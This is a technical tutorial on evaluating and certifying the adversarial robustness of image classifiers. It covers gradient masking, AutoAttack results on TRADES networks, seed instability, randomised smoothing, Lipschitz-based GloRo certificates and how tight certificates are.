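When PGD does better than an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, that is weaker evidence that the model has no gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the change in loss after small random shifts of the pixels. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the types where it did worse had no gradient masking. But the shifts were at most 0.001, so SPSA would stall just as PGD does on a loss surface that is flat over a wider range.

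### AutoAttack and its rivals

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks, which work as follows.

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss is PGD with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
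- Targeted Auto-PGD aims at one wrong class at a time. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one gap between class scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and succeeds if that perturbation is within ε.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. It uses no gradients.

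An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any one of them.

Two other attacks improve PGD itself. MultiTargeted runs it once for each wrong class, each time raising that class's score relative to the correct one. ODI-PGD (output-diversified initialisation) chooses more varied starting points. Random pixel noise often barely changes a network's outputs, so ODI-PGD first alters the image to push the outputs in a random direction, then starts the attack from there.

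Gradient-free search resists masking but can be inefficient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) says the standard remedy for masking is to add such a search to a set of attacks. The paper studies attackers who can change only a few pixels. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, a random search did worse than a gradient attack on three of five models, by 9.8 percentage points on one. Testers therefore need both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

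### What happened to the released networks

Zhang and colleagues published two trained networks and invited others to attack them. Their public leaderboard lists the networks' accuracy under each attack. It labels PGD "FGSM-20" or "FGSM-1,000", depending on the number of steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 99.48% |
| FGSM, one step | 61.06% | – |
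| PGD, 20 steps (CIFAR-10) or 40 (MNIST) | 56.61% | 96.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | 95.60% |
| FAB | 53.44% | 93.33% |
| Square Attack | – | 92.58% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | – |
| MultiTargeted | 53.07% | – |
| ODI-PGD | 53.01% | – |
| EWR-PGD, best entry | 52.92% | 92.47% |
| ITA | 53.85% | 92.46% |

The original PGD robust accuracy figures were too high by at least 3.69 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.61 on MNIST, or about 365 of the 10,000 test images in each case. The known robust error rose from 43.4% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10, but almost doubled on MNIST, from 3.9% to 7.5%.

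Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.18 points, although the FAB attack had already shown by June 2019 that it could fall at least 3 points further. A tester who checked only that PGD had converged would have missed this further drop.

The CIFAR-10 results then levelled off. AutoAttack, MultiTargeted, ODI-PGD and EWR-PGD search in different ways, yet their results are within 0.16 points of one another, and no entry has pushed accuracy below 52.92% since December 2020. The true robust accuracy is probably not far below that, though agreement between attacks doesn't prove it.

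On MNIST, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 3 points below the level left by 1,000 steps of PGD, even though it uses no gradients. This is a sign of mild gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues ran their own black-box test in 2019, using adversarial images made for other networks. The MNIST network classified 97.6% of those images correctly, compared with 96.07% under PGD. PGD was therefore the stronger attack, as expected when gradients aren't masked. The test didn't reveal the masking because its black-box attack was too weak.

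An overestimate of 3.6 points is small compared with the failure of many heuristic defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked several that relied on gradient masking, and four CIFAR-10 defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy at a radius of 0.031. Low-compute adversarial training can fail as badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained on single-step FGSM images had 84.89% natural accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The paper's own single-step method avoided this collapse, but its accuracy fell from 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD to 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap more than twice that of the TRADES network.

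### Equal settings, different seeds

The released networks come from only two training runs. Li, Liang and colleagues trained many more networks in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) and found that some had severe gradient masking. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, with ε = 8/255. Most of their experiments were on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

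The table compares two of their CIFAR-100 networks. Both runs had β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, and differed only in the random seed.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
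| AutoAttack, all four | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network did better than the regular one on natural accuracy and ten-step PGD, but it was only half as robust under AutoAttack. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack was the weakest against the regular network and by far the strongest against the unstable one.

Choosing which version of a network to keep can make this worse. Training produces a new version after every epoch (one pass through the training images), and Li and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping the version with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images. If PGD starts to fail at some epoch, PGD accuracy rises, so this practice tends to select the masked version.

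They then repeated the training ten times in each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100.

| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
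| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Small β, small batches and high learning rates all made masking more likely. At the default setting of β = 3 and a batch size of 256, seven of the ten runs failed. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most people do, removed the problem in three runs at β = 3 but not at β = 1, where three runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

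CIFAR-10 was much less prone to it. With a batch size of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none of six was unstable at either β = 3 or β = 6. Six runs is a small sample, though. A setting that fails 39% of the time would still produce six stable runs about 5% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs failed at β = 1 and all three failed at β = 3.

Zhang and colleagues released a CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 6, where instability is rare, and years of attacks on it have found no collapse in robust accuracy. They also reported 49.14% accuracy under PGD for a CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 1. The public leaderboard doesn't cover that network, so this result most needs testing with a fresh attack.

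### Detecting and repairing the failure

Li and colleagues measure masking with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point where PGD stopped. If x is the original image, x′ the final point and g the gradient of the loss there,

FOSC = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ⟨x + δ − x′, g⟩

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching pixels. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the formula becomes ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, minus ⟨x′ − x, g⟩. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 0.03, and PGD has moved them by +0.03 and +0.01. If the gradients are 4 and −2, the first term is 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 and the second is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, so FOSC is 0.08. All of it comes from the second pixel, which PGD should have moved by −0.03. If it had, and the gradients had stayed the same, FOSC would be zero.

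A high FOSC therefore means that PGD stopped before it had finished maximizing the loss, which is typical of a rugged loss surface. A low FOSC does not prove that the attack worked, because FOSC is also zero when rounding has made the gradient zero, and in that case the attack has achieved nothing.

In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD accuracy fluctuated only slightly. At the same time, the gradients at successive PGD steps began to point in different directions. In some epochs, the network even classified the adversarial training images more accurately than the unmodified ones, so the attack had clearly stopped working.

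Some runs recovered without help. In one, FOSC fell almost to zero at epoch 142, while accuracy on the training images dipped. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large change in the weights, which moved the network out of the rugged region.

Their repair imitates this. After each epoch they compute FOSC on the validation images. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, about 5% of that epoch's training. They also discard any version of the network with a high FOSC. The table gives average accuracies. The repaired runs used the same seeds as the unstable ones.

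| Runs | Natural | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Repaired | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The repair brought the unstable runs back to the level of the regular ones. Ten-step PGD still overestimates the repaired networks' robustness by about 4.5 points, as it does for regular runs, so evaluating them requires a stronger attack. Raising β to 6 is simpler and also prevented most failures, but it lowered natural accuracy somewhat. Li and colleagues tested only ResNet-18 networks, and larger ones may behave differently.

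They conclude that people should not fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for problems with more than two classes. Their evidence supports a narrower rule, that each network trained with TRADES should be tested with a strong attack, because a good result from the same code with another seed is no guarantee.

### The link to logit pairing

TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method that researchers abandoned after finding that it could make gradient attacks fail on models that were still vulnerable. Logit pairing penalises the distance between a network's logits (its raw class scores) for an original image and those for its attacked version. The TRADES robustness term similarly penalises a difference between two sets of class probabilities.

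Training can lower such a penalty by making the outputs truly stable within the radius, or by shaping the network so that PGD no longer finds the points where the outputs differ. Li and colleagues found signs of the second in the unstable run. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the batches where the failure began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they don't show why a smaller β should make the failure more common.

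Zhang and colleagues had stressed how TRADES differs from logit pairing. Logit pairing searches for images that raise the loss against the true label, then penalises a squared-distance type of mismatch between the model's outputs on the original and altered images, a penalty with no supporting theorem. TRADES searches for the altered image whose output disagrees most with the original's, and measures that disagreement with a calibrated loss. But calibration doesn't make the search more reliable, so if the search misses the worst image, a calibrated loss understates the disagreement just as any other loss would. Gradient masking doesn't contradict the TRADES theorem, because the robustness term, computed exactly, would have been large in the unstable run.

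### Training details that change the result

Small choices in the code can matter as much as the loss function. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings used in about twenty methods and found them highly inconsistent.

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images if training continues too long. The TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. Weight decay also differed between methods, and Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points.

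Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network, using the current batch's average and spread in "train" mode and stored averages in "eval" mode. The TRADES code generates its training attacks in eval mode. In Pang and colleagues' tests of ordinary adversarial training on six architectures, eval mode raised natural accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points. The choice of weight decay and mode could together shift robust accuracy by about 4 points.

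These details change the comparison between TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. The first three columns of figures below are for networks of the same size, WRN-34-10. The PGD attacks used 20 steps on the released TRADES network and 10 on Pang and colleagues' networks.

| | TRADES, released | Adversarial training, tuned | The same with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.92% | 86.07% | 86.09% |
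| PGD | 56.61% | 56.60% | 57.31% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | 52.19% | 53.00% |

Label smoothing trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. In Zhang and colleagues' original comparison, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 47.04% under PGD, 9.6 points below TRADES. Against a tuned version of that network, TRADES leads by at most 0.9 points under AutoAttack and has lower natural accuracy. Much of the original advantage therefore came from the training recipe. The tuned networks were also attacked at a slightly larger radius, 8/255 instead of 0.031. TRADES also benefits from tuning, and Pang and colleagues achieved the best AutoAttack results of the time by retraining it with better settings.

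A weak attack can also make a change to training look better than it is. Pang and colleagues tried stopping the training attack early, as in friendly adversarial training. Natural accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than 1 point. Under the stronger AutoAttack, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

### The best attacked accuracy today

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel identifies it as a WRN-94-16 network with a component called MeanSparse, which is added after adversarial training and removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average. No higher figure has appeared since.

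The underlying network was almost certainly trained with TRADES. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WRN-94-16 with the TRADES loss at β = 5. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unmodified images, the latter almost the same as the MeanSparse version's. Wang and colleagues set the earlier record of 70.69% in 2023 with much the same training method. *Auto-ART* (2026) still labels their network state of the art.

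Accuracy under attack with the same loss thus rose from 53% in 2019 to almost 74% in 2024, although the theorem didn't change. Bartoldson and colleagues used a far larger network, hundreds of millions of synthetic images from generative models, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training. Without extra data, a well-tuned TRADES recipe reached only 57% in experiments by Awasthi, Mao and colleagues.

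The last 1.6 points come from MeanSparse and are the least certain. MeanSparse removes small variations, which makes the network respond less to small changes but can also hide information from a gradient attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it gives some protection against mistaking a weakened attack for robustness. An adaptive attack, designed for this defence, would be a better test. RobustBench invites such attacks as a complement to AutoAttack, partly because new defences may become adapted to AutoAttack.

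Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data.

Some of the remaining "errors" may not be errors. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the 73.71% network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class, and some clearly showed another class. Excluding those 727 images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%. Many certificates assume that an image's true label never changes within ε. The panel was small, but its finding suggests that the label sometimes does change at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

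### A procedure for testing a network

1. Fix the trained network, the norm, the radius and the test images before attacking. Use the full test set if possible. With about 1,000 images, sampling alone gives a margin of roughly 3 points, nearly as large as the overestimate for the released TRADES networks.
2. Run FGSM, then PGD with 20, 100 and 1,000 steps and several random starts. It is a warning sign if FGSM beats PGD, or if accuracy is still falling at 1,000 steps.
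3. Increase the radius. Attacked accuracy should fall steadily, and once every pixel can change by more than half its range, it should be no better than guessing.
4. Repeat PGD with a loss based on the gap between class scores. Bartoldson and colleagues found that 40 steps of such an attack usually came within about 1 point of AutoAttack, at much lower cost. A large drop from the cross-entropy result suggests that the first loss was giving poor gradients.
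5. Run all of AutoAttack and compare Square Attack with Auto-PGD. If the black-box attack wins, suspect masking, even if the gap is small. Li and colleagues' threshold was 8 points and *Auto-ART* uses 15, and the 3-point gap on the TRADES MNIST network would pass both.
6. Compute FOSC, and check separately for zero gradients. Train with several seeds and attack every network, particularly if β is small or there are many classes.
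7. If any warning sign appears, or the network contains an unusual component, design an attack for it. Then count an image as correct only if it survived every attack, and report that figure with the list of attacks.

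## Turn a TRADES-trained model into a certified one

Attacks have lowered the accuracy of the released TRADES network on CIFAR-10 to 52.92%, but they can't show how much of that accuracy would survive stronger attacks. Certifying the network directly is impractical because verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). Researchers have instead used TRADES-style losses to train two kinds of model that are easier to certify. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and globally robust networks limit how fast the class scores can change. The certificates apply to these new models, not to the released TRADES network.

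### How a noisy vote becomes a radius

Randomised smoothing can start from any classifier, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose for the noisy image. Cohen and colleagues estimate this class and the probability that the base classifier chooses it as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
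2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because they selected the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote, using the error rate α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28.

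Suppose σ = 0.12 and the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound p is then about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.12 × 2.29 = 0.275. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image, or about 42 hours for the full test set.

The last step treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single rival. The full theorem allows a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share, and gives the radius

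R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

If p = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, this radius is 1.24σ, while the simpler formula gives 0.84σ. The simpler formula is still sound because it never gives a larger radius.

### In what sense the radius is tight

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. With two classes, the base classifier that loses the most votes is a linear one, whose decision boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. After the move, the candidate's share is

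Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The candidate's guaranteed share of the vote stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32, and a perturbation of size 0.2 leaves the candidate with at least 68% of the vote.

Cohen and colleagues call the radius R tight because no larger radius would be valid for every base classifier with the same vote shares. They prove that any perturbation longer than R changes the majority vote of at least one such classifier. Earlier guarantees for Gaussian smoothing were loose because every smoothed classifier was more robust than guaranteed.

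Like the "tightest" bound in the TRADES paper, this is a claim that a worst case exists, so an attack just outside the radius may still fail against a particular network. If the base classifier is linear, the radius computed from the exact vote shares equals the distance to the decision boundary. A deep network can have the same vote shares and be robust far beyond that radius.

### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

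The certificate is for ℓ2, but most of the TRADES results are for ℓ∞. If each of d pixel values can change by at most ε, the longest possible perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d. Dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by √d therefore gives a valid ℓ∞ radius.

On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and certifying 8/255 requires 1.74. The conversion is wasteful because an ℓ2 certificate of 0.435 also covers changes that the ℓ∞ attacker can't make, such as shifting one pixel value by 111 out of 255.

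The number of votes limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the maximum is 3.81σ. The table applies this to σ = 0.12.

| Votes against the candidate, out of 100,000 | Certified ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius, in 255ths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.434 | 1.998 |
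| 1,000 | 0.275 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.152 | 0.70 |

Four dissenting votes are enough to lose the certificate at 2/255. With only 10,000 votes, the maximum certified radius would be 0.384, which is too small to cover 2/255, so any network would have zero certified accuracy at that size.

More noise lowers the share of votes needed to certify a given radius. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.435 needs a p of only 0.959, but the network has to recognise images under twice as much noise. With 100,000 votes, the maximum radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, far short of the 1.74 needed for 8/255. Reaching 1.74 at that noise level would take about four trillion unanimous votes, or 19 years per image at Cohen and colleagues' speed. Reaching it with 100,000 votes would take a σ of at least 0.456, nearly half the range from black to white.

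### TRADES with smoothing

A larger certificate requires a base classifier that gives the same answer on almost every noisy copy. Blum and colleagues trained one by adding noise to both parts of the TRADES loss. For each image X and noise draw η, they minimised

L( f(X + η), Y ) + β · max over ‖X′ − X‖₂ ≤ 0.435 of L( f(X + η), f(X′ + η) )

These are the two terms of the TRADES loss, except that the network's inputs are all noisy, with the same noise added to the original image and the attacked one. The ℓ2 radius of 0.435 corresponds to 2/255.

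They trained a 110-layer residual network with σ = 0.12 and β = 6, using ten steps of PGD for the inner maximisation. They trained it for 55 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 50. They then applied Cohen and colleagues' procedure and divided each radius by √d.

This produced the 62.6% certified accuracy and 78.8% natural accuracy given earlier. Blum and colleagues don't report the number of votes or the error rate α for this experiment. If they used Cohen and colleagues' defaults and σ = 0.12, the model must have correctly labeled at least 99,997 of the 100,000 noisy copies of each certified image.

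PGD no longer affects whether the guarantee is valid. If it misses the worst perturbation during training, the network's predictions under noise may be less consistent and fewer inputs may be certified, but the certificates still hold at their stated confidence. The guarantee follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which applies however the base classifier was trained, so it doesn't depend on the TRADES theorem either.

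The closest comparison is with Hadi Salman and colleagues, who combined smoothing with ordinary adversarial training in 2019. Blum and colleagues copied their setup but replaced the adversarial training loss with TRADES. Certified accuracy rose 1.8 points, from 60.8% to 62.6%, but natural accuracy fell 3.3 points, from 82.1% to 78.8%, so the result is more a different trade-off than a clear improvement.

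Five deterministic methods in the same comparison had certified accuracies between 45.9% and 54.0%, and natural accuracies between 61.1% and 72.0%. Blum and colleagues took all the baselines from published results. They excluded models that used extra unlabelled data, ImageNet pre-training or ensembles, so the 62.6% was a record only among methods without those aids. They gave 70% as an example of acceptable accuracy for security-critical tasks, and no method's certified accuracy reached that level even at this small radius.

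### Which model the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the released TRADES network, which Zhang and colleagues trained on images without added noise. It also doesn't apply to the base network's prediction from a single run on an unmodified image.

One could apply smoothing to the released network, since the theorem holds for any base classifier. The certificates would be valid for the resulting vote, but they would probably cover few images and have small radii. At σ = 0.12, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 6.7, about 15 times the radius needed to cover ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network trained only on clean images may not recognise images this noisy.

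The classifier also has to run the vote for every prediction. This takes fewer copies than a certificate does, but the procedure abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the true majority, but can bring the leading class close enough to 50% that the procedure often abstains.

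### The cost of high dimensions

Dividing by √d shrinks the certified radius more on larger images. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so √d is 388. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, or an ℓ∞ radius of a third of a brightness step. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, or about two brightness steps, certified accuracy was 12%.

Other kinds of noise can't remove this factor. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove upper limits on the certifiable radius when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric and continuous. They use a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. Adding ε to every pixel shifts the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attacker therefore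 overcomes the noise once ε is on the order of σ/√d.

For generalised Gaussian noise, a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, they obtain a sharper limit. With two classes, the ℓ∞ radius is at most

4σ·√( ln(1/(1 − p)) ) / √d

When 100,000 votes are unanimous, this limit is 12.4σ/√d, compared with 3.81σ/√d for the Gaussian certificate, so another member of the family could increase the radius by a factor of at most 3.2. Uniform noise is much worse because its limit shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. At σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10, it can't certify a change of even 0.04 of a brightness step.

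Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, including one with dependence between pixels. They require that, for every base classifier, no perturbation within ε changes the prediction if the leading class's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than δ. The noise must then look almost the same after any permitted shift. More precisely, no event's probability may change by more than δ. In ℓ∞, at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts have an ℓ2 length of order ε√d, so the noise has to be wide in all those directions. They prove that its average variance per pixel must be at least

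ε²·d·(1 − δ) / (800·δ²)

For ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. The constant is loose because Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise it. For their own certificates at 2/255, where the vote was nearly unanimous, the formula gives a minimum standard deviation of only about 0.0003, but they used 0.12. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the noise must grow with d than to how much noise a particular dataset needs.

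Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in large images. But when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and increased σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified accuracy changed little at any given ℓ∞ radius. An enlarged image repeats the same information over more pixels, so a network can average out more noise. Cohen and colleagues likewise observe that higher-resolution images remain recognisable at higher σ. This suggests that high dimension is a serious obstacle only to the extent that the extra pixels carry new detail that the noise destroys.

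Both sets of limits also apply only when the certificate must hold for every base classifier with the given vote shares. A method that uses more information about the network can avoid them. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the images first, for example with principal component analysis.

### What has overtaken smoothing in ℓ∞

Deterministic methods that analyse the network itself now lead for ℓ∞ perturbations. De Palma describes "expressive" losses, which combine an attack with a provable bound, as the state of the art for ℓ∞ and smoothing as the most effective approach for ℓ2.

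One such loss, CC-IBP, uses a weighted average of two estimates of the worst margin around each training image. PGD's estimate may be too high, while interval bound propagation gives a provable lower bound that may be too low. If PGD finds a margin of 2, the lower bound is −4 and the bound has a weight of 0.1, the loss uses a margin of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. A weight of 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and a weight of 1 trains entirely on the bound. After training, a complete verifier checks each test image, so the certificate doesn't depend on PGD.

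An empirically robust network can still help as a teacher. De Palma trains a certifiable student whose internal features resemble those of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The student reaches much higher certified accuracy than the teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also uses a teacher and a student, both seven-layer convolutional networks. A TRADES network could in principle be the teacher, but the certificate would apply to the student.

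### Certificates from a margin and a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate divides the gap between the top two class scores by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink. Smoothing can be seen the same way. Brau and colleagues explain that if p is a class's exact vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance for any base network. Estimating p takes thousands of votes, whereas one run of the network is enough if its own scores have a known Lipschitz constant. The certificate is then also deterministic.

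For ordinary networks, the known bounds on this constant are far too large. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Leino, Wang and Fredrikson computed a bound of about 54,000 for a normally trained MNIST network. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the network's top score would have to exceed the second-highest by about 85,000. They therefore designed globally robust (GloRo) networks, which include the bound in training. Their MNIST version had a bound of 2.3, so a margin of 3.6 was enough to certify the same radius.

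A GloRo network adds one output, which stands for "not certified". Let j be the predicted class, y_i the score of class i, and K_ij an upper bound on how fast the difference between scores i and j can change. The extra score is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( y_i + ε·K_ij )

This is the highest score, relative to the predicted class, that any other class could reach within radius ε. If y_j is still higher, no perturbation within that radius can change the prediction.

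Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.8, and they certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, so they add 15.8 × 0.141 = 2.23 to each rival class's score. An image with scores of 5, 2.5 and 1 gets a certificate because the extra score is 2.5 + 2.23 = 4.73, which is below 5. If the second score were 3, the extra score would be 5.23, and the image wouldn't get a certificate.

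### A TRADES-style loss with a sound bound

Like TRADES, the GloRo loss has one term for correct answers, the usual cross-entropy, and one for stability. The stability term is a KL divergence between the network's class probabilities with and without the extra class. Training doesn't need to search for a perturbed image, because y_⊥ already accounts for the worst case. Leino and colleagues call the weight on the stability term λ, which corresponds to β in TRADES.

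Let q be the original network's probability for the correct class and u the probability of the extra class. The loss is then

−ln q − β·ln(1 − u)

This form takes the KL divergence from the original output to the extended one. Leino and colleagues print the two outputs in the opposite order, which under the usual convention would make the divergence infinite, because the original network gives the extra class no probability.

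For β of at least 1, this loss gives an upper bound on robust error, which TRADES cannot give when it uses PGD. If the prediction is wrong, q is at most one half, so the first term is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the prediction is right but uncertified, the extra class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the second term is at least ln(1 + q) and the total is again at least ln 2. The average loss over a set of images, divided by ln 2, is therefore an upper bound on robust error for those images. As with the TRADES bound, counting the wrong or uncertified images directly gives a bound that is at least as tight.

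The argument requires every K_ij to be a true upper bound. Leino and colleagues multiply the largest factors by which the individual layers can stretch their inputs. They estimate each factor with the power method, which approaches the correct value iteratively from below. They run only a few iterations during training, so the loss may briefly be too low. The power method has to run to convergence before certification. A sound certificate also needs correct code and careful arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues report exploitable flaws of this kind in GloRo.

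The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. ReLU and MinMax are activation functions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, while MinMax sorts pairs of values and so loses no information.

| Model | Natural | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, ReLU, cross-entropy | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| GloRo, ReLU, TRADES-style | 67.9% | 61.3% | 51.0% |
| GloRo, MinMax, TRADES-style | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
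| Randomised smoothing | 74.1% | – | 64.2% |

With ReLU, the TRADES-style loss raised certified accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.8. On MNIST it made no difference at a radius of 0.3 and added 1.8 points at 1.58. It added 2.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet, though that network also trained for twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-10, switching to MinMax raised certified accuracy by another 7.4 points and natural accuracy by 9.1.

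Smoothing certified 5.8 points more than the best GloRo network, but it took over ten hours to certify the test set, while GloRo took 0.4 seconds. Neither figure in the table can be compared with the 62.6% for TRADES with smoothing, because an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65 of a brightness step. Leino and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer bound is loose when computed directly in ℓ∞, and recommended methods designed for that norm.

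## Measure how tight a certificate is

A tight certificate proves nearly all the robustness a model has. The smoothed TRADES classifier has a certified accuracy of 62.6% and a natural accuracy of 78.8%, so its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two. Tightness varies widely between methods and networks. Many comparisons of certified and attacked accuracy don't measure it, because the two figures come from different networks.

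### Two measures

The simplest measure is attacked accuracy minus certified accuracy, for the same model, images, norm and radius. In the earlier ten-image example, it was 70% − 40% = 30 points. For a single image, a measure is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack finds, divided by the certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that the distance to the decision boundary is the largest certified radius an image can have, so a perfect attack and a perfect proof would give a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1 means the certificate is false.

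Both measures mix the weakness of the attack with the looseness of the proof:

attacked − certified = (attacked − robust) + (robust − certified)

found / certified = (found / true) × (true / certified)

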